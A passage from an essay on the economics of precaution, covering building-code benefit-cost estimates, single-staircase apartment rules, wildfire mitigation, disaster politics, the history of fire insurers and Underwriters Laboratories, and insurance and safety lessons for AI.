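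For some measures, the value assigned to a life affects the result more than the discount rate does. The Institute estimates that federal grants against wind damage, which cost $13.6 billion over 23 years, will eventually save $70 billion. But $62 billion of this comes from avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, and the remaining $8 billion would not cover the cost. If the Institute had valued deaths and injuries at a tenth of its figure, the grants would only just break even.

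The simulated hazards also need checking against real ones. Measured losses in Florida gave benefit-cost ratios of about 3 to 8 for the state's hurricane code, somewhat below the Institute's 10 for hurricane rules. The wildfire estimates look less plausible. The Institute expects retrofits of 2.5 million homes to save $430 billion, which is equivalent to about $11.8 billion a year over 75 years at a 2.2% discount rate. If losing a home costs $978,000, as Baylis and Boomhower estimated for California, the retrofits would have to save about 12,000 homes every year. The fires they studied in five western states destroyed only about 1,200 homes a year between 2003 and 2020.

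Their list omits some fires, the Institute also counts nearby businesses, and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 destroyed 11,500 single-family homes. But the country would need a disaster on that scale almost every year to justify the $430 billion.

Several of the study's funders had an interest in high ratios. The International Code Council, which publishes the model codes, helped pay for the part on adopting them, along with an insurers' research institute, the American Institute of Architects and the National Fire Protection Association, which also writes codes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which awards many of the grants, paid for the part on grants and on exceeding the codes. The housing department paid for the 2019 edition. Thirteen experts developed the method and the Institute had 24 independent experts review it, which gives some protection against bias. With an estimated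 ratio of 11:1, the codes would also remain worthwhile if the true benefits were only a fifth of the estimate.

### Late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* studies hazards that governments were slow to control. Its first volume (2001) drew 12 lessons from 14 case studies, and a second volume followed in 2013. In one case, a British factory inspector reported harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999. By 1965, a link between asbestos and a rare cancer was plausible but unproven. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos that year instead of in 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in clean-up and compensation. One would have to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of 28 more years without asbestos, which builders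 had used partly to protect buildings from fire.

The Agency asked its authors to judge each decision by what people knew at the time, according to *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, an article on the environmental news site edie. This guards against hindsight but not against selection bias, because the Agency had picked hazards that turned out to be real. The Agency also looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found no case strong enough to include. One candidate for later study was the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began.

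The European Environment Agency gave this gap as one reason for the second volume. In it, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner review 88 cases that critics alleged were false alarms, and judge only four to be so. The four are the American response to a corn disease in the early 1970s, the 1976 swine flu vaccinations in the United States, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, and fears about irradiated food. They conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced" (quoted by the Nature Institute).

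An article published by Cambridge Network, a British business network, objects to the definition behind the count. A case qualified as a false alarm only if there had been preventive regulation and scientists were highly confident that the risk was low. The definition therefore excludes scares that led the public to avoid a harmless product no government had regulated, as well as regulations of risks that scientists were still debating. Hansen and Tickner placed some of the other 84 cases in a category of unsettled disputes, so four is better read as the number of proven false alarms than as the total.

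Their count is still informative, because the critics presumably chose the cases that looked most like overreactions. If most of those were not overreactions, the critics have probably exaggerated. But four in 88 is not the share of all precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. To estimate that share, researchers would have to start with warnings listed before anyone knew which were right. One such collection has more than 40 public warnings from 1947 to 1973. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to judge them with hindsight and look for signs that distinguish true warnings from false.

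A government that had almost no false alarms would probably be acting too late, because a cheap precaution against a large loss can be worth taking even if it will probably prove unnecessary, as with the brewery in Van Nuys. Governments can also do too much, because even a real danger can cost more to remove than the harm it does.

### Forecasts of what a precaution will cost

The European Environment Agency also argues that precaution can encourage innovation, particularly if governments support it with well-designed regulations or taxes. If so, regulators who estimate costs in advance would tend to overestimate them, because they cannot foresee the cheaper methods that companies will invent.

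In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared cost estimates made before and after 28 regulations took effect. The earlier estimate of total cost was too high in 14 cases and too low in three.

But for rules from the American environmental and workplace safety agencies, forecasts of the cost per factory or per ton of pollution were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as too high. Forecasts of total cost were too high largely because the rules led to smaller changes than regulators expected. Some companies did not comply, and others would have cut their pollution anyway.

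So the benefits were probably smaller than expected too. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to make 1,000 factories each install a $10,000 device that yields $30,000 in benefits. If only 600 factories install it, the total cost falls from $10 million to $6 million and the benefits fall from $30 million to $18 million, so the benefit-cost ratio is still 3. If all 1,000 factories install the device and its price falls to $7,000, the ratio rises to 4.3.

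Harrington and his colleagues did find that forecasts consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Companies under these rules can look for the cheapest way to cut pollution, whereas builders have less freedom to cut costs when a code prescribes a particular wall or staircase. The study is therefore a weak reason to expect building codes to cost less than forecast. Its 28 rules may also not be typical, because it included only rules that someone had already re-examined.

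### How much a year of life costs

Even an accurate forecast is little help in judging whether money spent on a precaution would do more good elsewhere. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States, from medical treatment to pollution control. Some saved more than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life they saved.

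| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved (1993 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

If society values a life with 40 years left at $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000. The typical measure against toxic substances cost $2.8 million per year of life saved, more than ten times that value. The same money could have saved about 58 years of life if spent on typical measures against injuries. This is a stronger objection to excessive precaution than a list of false alarms, because it applies even if all the substances were dangerous.

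The comparison understates the benefits of pollution rules because it leaves out preventing nonfatal illnesses and protecting wildlife. The list also includes proposals that governments never adopted, so some of the apparent waste never happened. Building codes do well on this measure. The Institute's earthquake rules cost $600 million and avoid $3 billion in property damage, so their net cost per life saved is negative.

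### One staircase or two

Most American building codes require two staircases in apartment buildings of more than three storeys. In 2025 Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research foundation, and the Center for Building in North America argued that small buildings of up to six storeys need only one. They trace the rule to a fire in New York in 1860 that spread up a single wooden staircase and killed ten people. New York responded by requiring a second way out, while European governments generally restricted materials that burn. American codes have mostly kept the rule, although new apartment buildings now have sprinklers, self-closing doors and fire-rated walls.

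Pew estimates that requiring a second staircase accounts for 6% to 13% of construction costs for a small building of four to six storeys, compared with about 1% for three decades of stricter rules on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes. The staircase and its corridor also take up about 7% of the floor area, and many small plots have no room for them. One study estimated that allowing a single staircase could allow 130,000 homes to be built on vacant land near public transport in and around Boston.

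New York City allows one staircase in buildings of up to six storeys if each floor is small. Pew identified 4,440 modern buildings of this kind and searched fire records and news reports from November 2012 to March 2024. Two fires had killed three residents of these buildings, a rate of about five deaths per million residents a year. The city's other homes had 465 deaths, which was also about five per million residents a year. Neither fire seems to have sent smoke or flames into the staircase, so a second staircase would probably not have saved anyone. A death in Seattle, in a building that may not count as four storeys, did not appear to involve the staircase either.

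Three deaths are very few to base a rule on. Even if these buildings were twice as dangerous as other homes, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing three deaths or fewer. The comparison also favors them, because many of the other homes are old and have no sprinklers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Modern Multifamily Buildings Provide the Most Fire Protection* (2025) gives a national rate for 2023 of 1.2 deaths per million in modern apartments and 7.7 in older ones. At the modern rate, the New York buildings would have had about 0.7 deaths instead of three. Two fires are too few to show whether the New York buildings are more dangerous than other modern buildings or equally safe.

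Pew also cites evidence from the Netherlands, where buildings with one staircase are common. Their residents die in fires about as often as other Dutch people, but firefighters rescue them more often. A Dutch study found that self-closing apartment doors could reduce the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

Pew adds that new apartments protect people who would otherwise live in older, more dangerous ones. This resembles Wildavsky's complaint that nobody counts the people a blocked technology would have saved. But if other tenants move into the older apartments, the national death rate may fall by less than Pew's figures suggest.

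Fire-safety organisations strongly disagree. The NFPA's codes allow one staircase in small buildings of up to four storeys, but its *What the Pew Trusts Report Gets Right—and Wrong—About Fire Protection* (2025) calls six storeys dangerous and objects that Pew relied on data from big cities. The fullest case is in *Single-Stair Buildings Increase Risk* (2026), by the International Association of Fire Fighters (IAFF), a union in the United States and Canada. It describes the staircase as a single point of failure, because residents have to come down it while firefighters carry hoses up. In a simulation by California's fire agency, sharing the staircase in this way lengthened an evacuation from 2 minutes 23 seconds to 6 minutes 35 seconds. About 8% to 10% of apartment fires start in corridors or staircases, where they most threaten a single exit.

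The union also points out that deaths in apartment fires fell by about 61% between 1980 and 2023, and credits stricter codes. Sprinklers may well account for much of the drop, but the second staircase probably does not, because codes already required it before 1980.

In May 2026 a fire in a Manhattan apartment building with one staircase killed three people. IAFF's *Deadly Manhattan fire exposes dangers of single-stair apartment design* (2026) treats it as a warning against new single-stair designs. The building was probably older than the ones Pew studied, because some residents tried to get out by fire escapes, which New York has not allowed on new buildings since 1968. The fire shows how deadly a smoke-filled staircase can be, but it is much weaker evidence about buildings with sprinklers.

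IAFF's *Single Stairways in Multifamily Buildings* (2024) asks legislatures not to bypass the bodies that write model codes, because their rules draw on data from past tragedies. This is a reasonable defence of rules whose purpose people have forgotten, but a record of tragedies can't show when a later safety measure has made an older one unnecessary. Pew's researchers found no American study of whether apartment buildings specifically need a second exit. At least seven states have relaxed the second-exit rule since 2024 anyway, according to Newser's *2-Staircase Apartment Complexes Are Slowly Vanishing*.

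Minnesota's legislature asked for a study first. The draft *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study* (Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues, 2025) traced what would happen after a fire started, depending on which protections failed. Almost 97% of the risk came from sprinklers that released no water. The number of staircases mattered only if the sprinklers failed to control the fire and someone had left both the apartment and staircase doors open. The study found that firefighters climbing past residents made little difference in buildings this small, though it had few data on how fire crews operate in them.

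The union cites the same 97% as a reason to keep the second staircase, because sprinklers fail. In Minnesota they work in about 88% of fires. If each door stood open in a fifth of fires, and the failures were independent, the sprinklers and both doors would fail together in about one fire in 200. But the failures may have a common cause, since a landlord who neglects the sprinklers may neglect the doors too. If both doors were open whenever the sprinklers failed, all three would fail in about one fire in eight. One of the two New York buildings in Pew's study had illegally divided apartments, and investigators found a propane tank in the stairwell.

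Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of what a second staircase is worth. The New York buildings have about 15 residents each. If a second staircase prevented every fire death in a building, it would be worth about $740 a year at $10 million a life, or $27,000 over 75 years at the Institute's discount rate. Contractors quoted $190,000 to $380,000 for a staircase in a six-storey building.

The main doubt about this estimate is that it could miss a rare fire that fills the only staircase with smoke and kills many people at once. Pew found no such fire in roughly 40,000 building-years, but a record of that length can't rule out one every 13,500 building-years. At that rate, if each fire killed ten people, preventing them all would be worth about $270,000 per building, enough to pay for a second staircase in some buildings. Cheaper measures may give much of the same protection. Baldassarra and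 colleagues calculated that smoke detectors in the corridors, or maintenance that raised sprinkler reliability from 88% to 96%, would make an eight-level building with one staircase no riskier than the four-level ones that Minnesota already allows.

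## Who pays for protection in advance: households, voters and insurers

People often don't pay for protection that looks worthwhile in a benefit-cost model. Sometimes they are right not to, because much of the benefit would go to others or because the measure isn't worth its cost in their particular case. Baylis and Boomhower estimate, for example, that a full wildfire retrofit pays only where the yearly chance of fire is at least about 1.5%, and few Californian homes face a risk that high. But they also think that people protect their homes too little, because homeowners misjudge the risk, ignore the effect on neighbours and buy insurance in a market that works badly. Some protection is also much cheaper than a full retrofit. CalMatters (2025) cites an estimate that hardening a two-storey house against fire costs from $2,000 to more than $100,000, and clearing dead leaves from a gutter takes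 only an afternoon.

### What households do

Californians seem fairly diligent about wildfire protection by their own account. In Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Comprehensive survey reveals gaps in wildfire risk mitigation knowledge*, 79% to 91% of residents surveyed in California and Oregon said they had cut back vegetation or done similar work at some point, and 63% to 79% said they did it at least once a year. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) notes that many communities report fairly high compliance with the rules on clearing space around houses, but it thinks hundreds of thousands of homes probably still don't meet them.

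Inspectors find much less preparation than residents report in surveys. *High fire hazard Wildland Urban Interface (WUI) residences in California* (Wilkin, Benterou and Stasiewicz, 2025) compared 176 homes at five mountain sites with California's code and two voluntary standards. Most residents had done little of what the standards required or recommended, and few had dealt with 80% of the items, the study's threshold for "harm reduction". Residents did worst on jobs that need repeating, such as keeping leaves off the roof. That may explain some of the gap between inspections and surveys, since someone who clears the garden every May can truthfully say so and still fail an inspection in October.

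The typical Californian home in a fire zone may do even worse, because the researchers chose places where they expected residents to be highly motivated, and the residents had agreed to take part. However, a count of items is only a rough measure of danger. A house with a fireproof roof and a badly placed woodpile may be safer than one with a flammable roof and a well-placed woodpile.

In *Quantifying wildfire mitigation activities done by residents* (2026), Wilkin, Stasiewicz and colleagues also report interviews with residents and local fire professionals. Some residents lacked the money, time or physical strength for the work. Others wanted to keep trees that shaded the house or held a slope in place. Some doubted that their own efforts would help if their neighbors did nothing. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) reports that homeowners also generally rated their property's wildfire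 risk lower than trained assessors did.

*Homeowner wildfire risk mitigation, community heterogeneity, and fire adaptedness* found that the only consistent predictor of how well people cleared their land was how well their neighbours had cleared theirs. This is slightly surprising, because people with careful neighbours would do less themselves if they simply relied on the protection from next door. Perhaps clearing one plot seems more worthwhile when the next one is clear too, or perhaps similar people live on similar land.

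Wilkin and colleagues recommend reducing the amount of upkeep a house needs, for instance with a smooth metal roof that sheds leaves. This moves much of the decision from the occupant to the builder, who pays for the roof but won't live in the house. A builder who spends extra on fire protection will recover the money only if buyers can recognise a safer house and will pay more for it. Buyers do seem to pay more for homes built under California's codes, which they can identify by looking up the year a house was built. A builder's claim to have exceeded the code is much harder to check, particularly once siding covers the walls. Landlords also have less reason to pay for protection, because they don't bear the loss when a fire kills tenants or destroys their belongings.

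The state could pay owners to retrofit. An article from the Hoover Institution objects that subsidies of up to $40,000 per household would treat owners as entitled to neglect basic precautions, and would make taxpayers support people's choice to live in dangerous places. This is a good objection if nearly all the benefit goes to the owner. But a fireproof house also protects the houses around it, and that could justify a grant covering the neighbours' share of the benefit. Such a grant would usually be far smaller than the cost of a full retrofit.

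### What voters reward

Governments can pay for protection that households won't buy, but politicians may win few votes by doing so. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage a year.

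The study covers the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. Healy and Malhotra went through federal spending records and classed each programme as relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, or preparedness, such as flood control. They then estimated an equation for the share of the vote that the president's party won in each county:

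vote share = effect of the county + effect of the year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

The county term removes lasting differences between places, and the year term removes whatever affected the whole country that year, such as the state of the economy. Spending covers the three years before the election and is measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per person, so that a few very large payments don't dominate the result.

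Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points. In a separate calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% nationwide increase in relief spending would cost about $122 million and win about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on vote share was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term.

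Voters' apparent preference for relief over prevention could also be a preference for direct payments. Healy and Malhotra separated relief paid directly to individuals from relief spent on shared needs, such as removing debris, and found that only the direct payments won votes. Voters gave no credit for public works either before or after a disaster. Because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, there is too little evidence to tell how voters would respond to a payment for strengthening their own roof.

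Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by comparing each county's disaster damage with its preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. They adjusted for earlier damage because counties get more of this money after a bad period, and the next period would probably be better anyway. A 1% increase in spending appeared to reduce damage by 0.134% before this adjustment, and by 0.105% after they also adjusted for spending on emergency response.

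Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, which here means the three years before an election, so a 0.105% reduction saves about $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending over two cycles was about $6.7 million, so each dollar spent saves $7.37 in a single cycle. The work keeps protecting people in later cycles, but the value of that protection falls by about a third each cycle, because Healy and Malhotra assume that the work wears out at 6% a year and discount the future at 4%. Over all cycles, each dollar spent saves about $15.

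The $15 figure is very imprecise. The statistical margin of error alone allows anything from about $3 to $27, a range that includes the National Institute of Building Sciences' estimate of $6 for federal grants. Turning percentages into dollars also assumes that preparedness cuts damage by the same proportion in a huge disaster as in a small one. And $15 is an average, so if the government had funded the most urgent projects first, the next dollar would save less, as Healy and Malhotra point out. But spending was so low compared with the damage that the next dollar was probably still a good investment.

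Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would reward candidates for it. Respondents could say this without having to pay the taxes or give up the relief, and the samples were not random. But Gilens and colleagues also found that state and local ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

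The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Voters decide directly whether to pay for a levee on a ballot measure, but in a presidential election they can reward spending on a levee only if they know that it exists and who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters lack this information, and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief. Healy and Malhotra found that even the largest projects won no votes, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but they did not measure news coverage.

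They also describe Project Impact, a programme that gave 57 communities highly visible grants of $500,000 or $1 million in the late 1990s. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the vote for the president's party was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. Officials chose the communities, so this is only weak evidence that publicity helps.

Public interest in prevention may also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood and hurricane protection their top concern. The drop is large, though the questions differed and engineers had repaired a good deal in the meantime.

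### How insurance can make safety profitable

Insurers pay for fires, so they have a financial reason to prevent them that voters and builders may lack. But insurance can make owners more careless. Suppose a warehouse has an expected fire loss of $1,000 a year, and its owner pays a premium of $1,300. New wiring would remove the danger for $5,000. If the insurer charges every warehouse the same, the owner who rewires spends $5,000 and saves nothing, because the insurer would have paid for the fire. If the insurer takes $1,000 off the annual premium for safe wiring, the owner recovers the cost in five years. The insurer has to check the wiring, though, or owners will claim the discount without doing the work. It can also refuse to cover a dangerous building, which is a serious threat to anyone who needs a mortgage.

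In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, asked his insurer for such a discount. His mill was among the first in the country with fire doors and built-in sprinklers, according to Hagley, a museum and library of business history. The insurer refused, at a time when premiums were rising for all mills regardless of their record. Allen and other mill owners then set up their own company, the first of the factory mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen* says that it inspected every insured plant each year. FM's *Our history*, an account by the mutuals' modern successor, says that policyholders got back any premiums left at the end of the policy. This meant that the mill owners kept the savings if there were fewer fires.

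FM reports that losses fell dramatically, but the mutuals accepted only "good risk" factories, which would have had fewer fires anyway, so the fall doesn't show how much the inspections achieved. The companies' growth is better evidence that owners found the arrangement worthwhile. Atkinson (1900), the president of one of the mutuals, wrote that they insured about $1 billion of property by 1900. He thought theirs was the only insurance system whose main purpose was to prevent losses. The mutuals had also opened laboratories in 1886 to test sprinklers and other equipment, according to the short biography *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*.

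Discounts seem to work less well for households today. Florida requires insurers to give discounts of up to 47% of the premium for features such as stronger roof fastenings. Ge, Kalda and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Adaptation*, examined more than 18 million policy records from Citizens, the state's insurer of last resort, to see whether higher premiums led people to earn these discounts. When a premium rises from $3,000 to $4,000, a 20% discount grows from $600 to $800, which makes a new roof more attractive, but the higher bill also leaves the household less money to pay for one.

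A house with a worn-out roof may get both a higher premium and a new roof, so simply comparing premiums with protection would mislead. Ge and colleagues instead used the average change in rates for other policies in the same postcode that renewed in the same month. They found no significant effect on average, but when premiums rose, households in areas with expensive homes added protection, while those in cheaper areas did less. Higher premiums may thus widen the gap between well-protected and badly protected neighbourhoods.

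The study is less informative about very large premium increases because Florida law historically limited Citizens' increases to 10% a year. A $600 discount could therefore grow by only about $60 in one year, which gives homeowners little reason to replace a roof.

An insurer's refusal to provide cover may be a stronger incentive. After the Camp Fire, homeowners in Paradise struggled to find affordable insurance, and the town added a wildfire standard from an insurers' research institute to its rules. In January 2025 Mercury became the first major insurer to write new homeowners' policies there since the fire, according to *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025). By August it had issued only fifty policies, although people had rebuilt more than 2,600 homes.

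### Fire insurers and the founding of Underwriters Laboratories

Some dangers are so widespread that one company has little reason to pay to reduce them. If an insurer with 5% of a city's business paid for better hydrants, its competitors would get 95% of the savings. American fire insurers dealt with this by acting together. Seventy-five companies founded the National Board of Fire Underwriters in 1866, and by 1875 its members collected over 90% of the country's fire premiums, so together they would receive nearly all the savings from any improvement they paid for.

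Insurers had good reason to want fewer fires. Crawford and Goh report that American fire insurers lost nearly $80 million on underwriting between 1860 and 1907, and that the 1906 San Francisco earthquake and fire alone wiped out all their underwriting profits since 1860. The Board published a model building code in 1905. After the Baltimore fire, it also spent $183,635 on sending inspectors to 55 large cities. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of the cities had spent $5 million on fire defences, or about $27 for every dollar the insurers had spent on inspections. The cities might have spent some of that money anyway because of the Baltimore fire.

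Electricity gave insurers a chance to act earlier. William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston, asked his employer to set up a system for testing electrical products before they went on sale, but it refused. Meanwhile, Chicago was building its 1893 World's Fair out of plaster and jute, with miles of electric wire. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, says that in 1892 the fair's insurers considered refusing cover. In response, the fair's director strengthened its fire brigade and water supply and planned stricter inspections. The insurers brought in Merrill to examine the wiring, and wrote the policies at least partly because of his work.

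In 1894 two insurers' associations paid for Merrill to open a laboratory in Chicago. The next year he and his staff did 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. By 1916 the laboratory, now called Underwriters Laboratories, was spending $300,000 a year. Manufacturers paid it to inspect their products because buyers and insurers trusted its label.

This was closer to foresight than most of the building codes were. Although the insurers remembered the Chicago fire of 1871, they began examining the wiring before the fair opened, and went on to pay for research into a technology that was still new. Their work also cost little, because they tested products instead of trying to predict which building would burn. Good wiring could not make the fair safe, however. Twelve firemen died there in 1893 when a badly designed smokestack collapsed during a fire, and another fire destroyed the empty buildings a year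 later.

Fire codes also made money for the people who wrote them. *Double Vision* (Places Journal, 2021) describes the 1895 meeting that led to the National Fire Protection Association. Five of the six men there worked for insurers, and the sixth was president of a sprinkler manufacturer. They met to discuss financial losses, and *Double Vision* argues that the codes have served both public safety and industry ever since. Companies that sell building products still sponsor the conferences where officials revise the model codes.

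The sprinkler maker's motive doesn't make sprinklers less effective. The conflict of interest matters more when what benefits insurers doesn't benefit others. An insurer gains from a rule that costs owners $10,000 and prevents $6,000 of fire damage, at least until competition brings premiums down. Insurers of buildings and goods also have little reason to worry about people, as was the case with Hartford Steam Boiler's early policies. Crawford and Goh, who admire what the insurers achieved, add that the insurers' research helped to justify high premiums when the public was complaining about them.

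### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data theft, but its critics say it has done little to improve security. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar criticism. In the roughly twenty years the market took to mature, insurers never developed a reliable way to verify what their customers were doing, and although they could price the risk, they could do little to reduce it.

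However, CSIS also credits insurers with considerable influence. Their questionnaires for applicants became the standard checklist for corporate security while Congress was passing only narrow laws. Both claims may be true. A company can honestly answer that it requires a second password check for remote access and still have one forgotten server that doesn't. To find out how much the checklist helped, researchers would have to compare break-ins at similar companies with and without strict insurers.

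Hacking is also harder to insure against than fire. A sprinkler that worked last year will probably work this year, but hackers look for ways round existing defences, so insurers' records of past losses go out of date. Fire inspectors can also see whether a door closes, while a weakness in software may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

### Insurance for AI

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, and lawyers and insurers generally take them to cover it. But according to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and the news site The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, but CSIS expects many to start doing so when policies come up for renewal.

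Insurers are understandably cautious, because they have few past losses to learn from and can't see which AI models a customer uses, what it uses them for or whether the controls it describes exist. Many customers also rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay $10 million a year, and its bill should exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the companies use one model and it fails for everyone at once, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $1 billion bill about once a century. Fire insurers faced the same problem when whole cities burned. The 1906 San Francisco fire nearly ruined some of them, but they kept selling fire insurance.

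A few insurers offer conditional cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool itself, and Beazley asks customers how they govern their use of AI. This resembles what the factory mutuals did, but the policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, while some lawsuits run into billions.

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This is plausible for a small company whose clients demand proof of insurance, but much less convincing for the largest AI developers. CSIS itself reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have kept operating without insurance for most of what they might have to pay. If insurers withdraw, they may slow cautious users of AI but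 have little influence on the companies that build it.

CSIS proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology collect reports of AI incidents, as a confidential system already does for aviation, so that insurers have some loss data to base prices on. This would be cheap and seems clearly useful, though it would provide little information about disasters that have never happened. CSIS also proposes that state regulators meet to review the exclusions before insurers settle on standard wording.

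CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to check companies' AI systems against published standards. If AI companies paid these auditors, the auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as the steamboat inspectors of 1838. An insurer that has to pay for failures would have more reason to insist on a strict auditor, so licensed audits would probably work better if insurers used them to decide whom to cover.

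The most expensive proposal is a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much American nuclear operators have to pay after an accident. The backstop could persuade insurers to stay in the market. But if private insurers covered the first $5 billion of a $50 billion disaster and taxpayers covered the rest, premiums would reflect only a tenth of the possible loss. Developers would then have too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, unless the government charged for its share of the risk and charged less for safer systems.

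## The comparison of AI with buildings and boilers

Insurers learned to price fires and boiler explosions because there were many of them and their causes changed slowly. The more closely AI resembles a building or a boiler, the more useful that history is to AI developers and regulators. Engineers were already making the comparison for ordinary software in the early 1990s.

### Boilers, fires and software

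Nancy Leveson first presented her history of steam boilers to software engineers in 1992 and published it in 1994. IEEE PSES reprinted it in 2021. When she wrote it, computers were taking control of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical machines. They had caused few accidents, which Leveson attributed to people's restraint in using them for dangerous work. But she thought that restraint was fading, and that methods for writing reliable software lagged behind computer hardware, much as boilers had lagged behind the engines they supplied.

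One of Leveson's examples is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Such machines usually had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam when something is wrong. The designers of the Therac-25 left them out because they trusted the software to do the same job. Leveson counts seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, before the manufacturer added hardware protection.

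She also compares two computer systems for shutting down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The Canadian one had about 6,000 lines of deliberately simple code, which engineers could check thoroughly. The British one, planned for Sizewell B, had 100,000 lines, too many to check as thoroughly. It also controlled the reactor during normal operation, which broke an old rule that the control and shutdown systems should be independent so that one fault can't disable both.

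Thomas Edison campaigned against high-voltage electricity, as Watt had against high-pressure steam, but they only delayed these technologies. The engineer Elihu Thomson also considered high voltage too dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that they would give a company a commercial advantage. Leveson thought Thomson's approach was more practical for software than trying to keep computers out of dangerous systems.

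In his fire safety essay for The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford argues that many partial defences, rather than a single invention, put an end to great city fires. These included better pumps and hydrants, alarms, electric light, brick walls and unlocked exits. If a fire doubles in size every minute, for example, an alarm that sounds five minutes sooner lets the crew fight it at a thirty-second of the size. Crawford expects AI to become safe in the same piecemeal way. He criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable.

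Several partial defences give less protection if a single cause can disable them all, as with the safety valves in one factory hall. If five defences each stop half the accidents that reach them, only about 3% get through. But a company in a hurry may cut back its testing, monitoring and review together. If haste disables all five defences a tenth of the time, about 13% of accidents get through.

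*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the AI industry has failed to learn from six causes of disaster, including haste. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. It means that a model can have an excellent AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories, and still be part of a dangerous system.

| Cause | Earlier example | Counterpart in AI |
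|---|---|---|
| Underestimating risk | *Challenger* space shuttle | Treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who can't block a release |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl | Rapid releases in an "AI race" |
| No appetite for bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harms |
| Assuming that safe parts make a safe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters and on models that check other models |
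| Shifting the blame to operators | Air France flight 447 | A human supervisor with little real control |

These causes are plausible, but a list of disasters can't show how much each one raises the risk.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI because they think such questions distract from the harms that real systems cause. The comparison with earlier disasters does not support this rejection. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, whether present bias or a future catastrophe. They think defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude useful work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical research on what goals an AI should have and proposals to license large models.

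Comparing AI with buildings and boilers can be useful even where the comparison fails. Similarly, Hatz (2025), who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, concludes that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

### Five conditions that helped make buildings safe

Builders and engineers had several advantages. Failures were frequent and survivable, the physics stayed the same, and engineers could measure load and strength in the same units. One failure seldom caused all the others, and someone identifiable paid for the damage.

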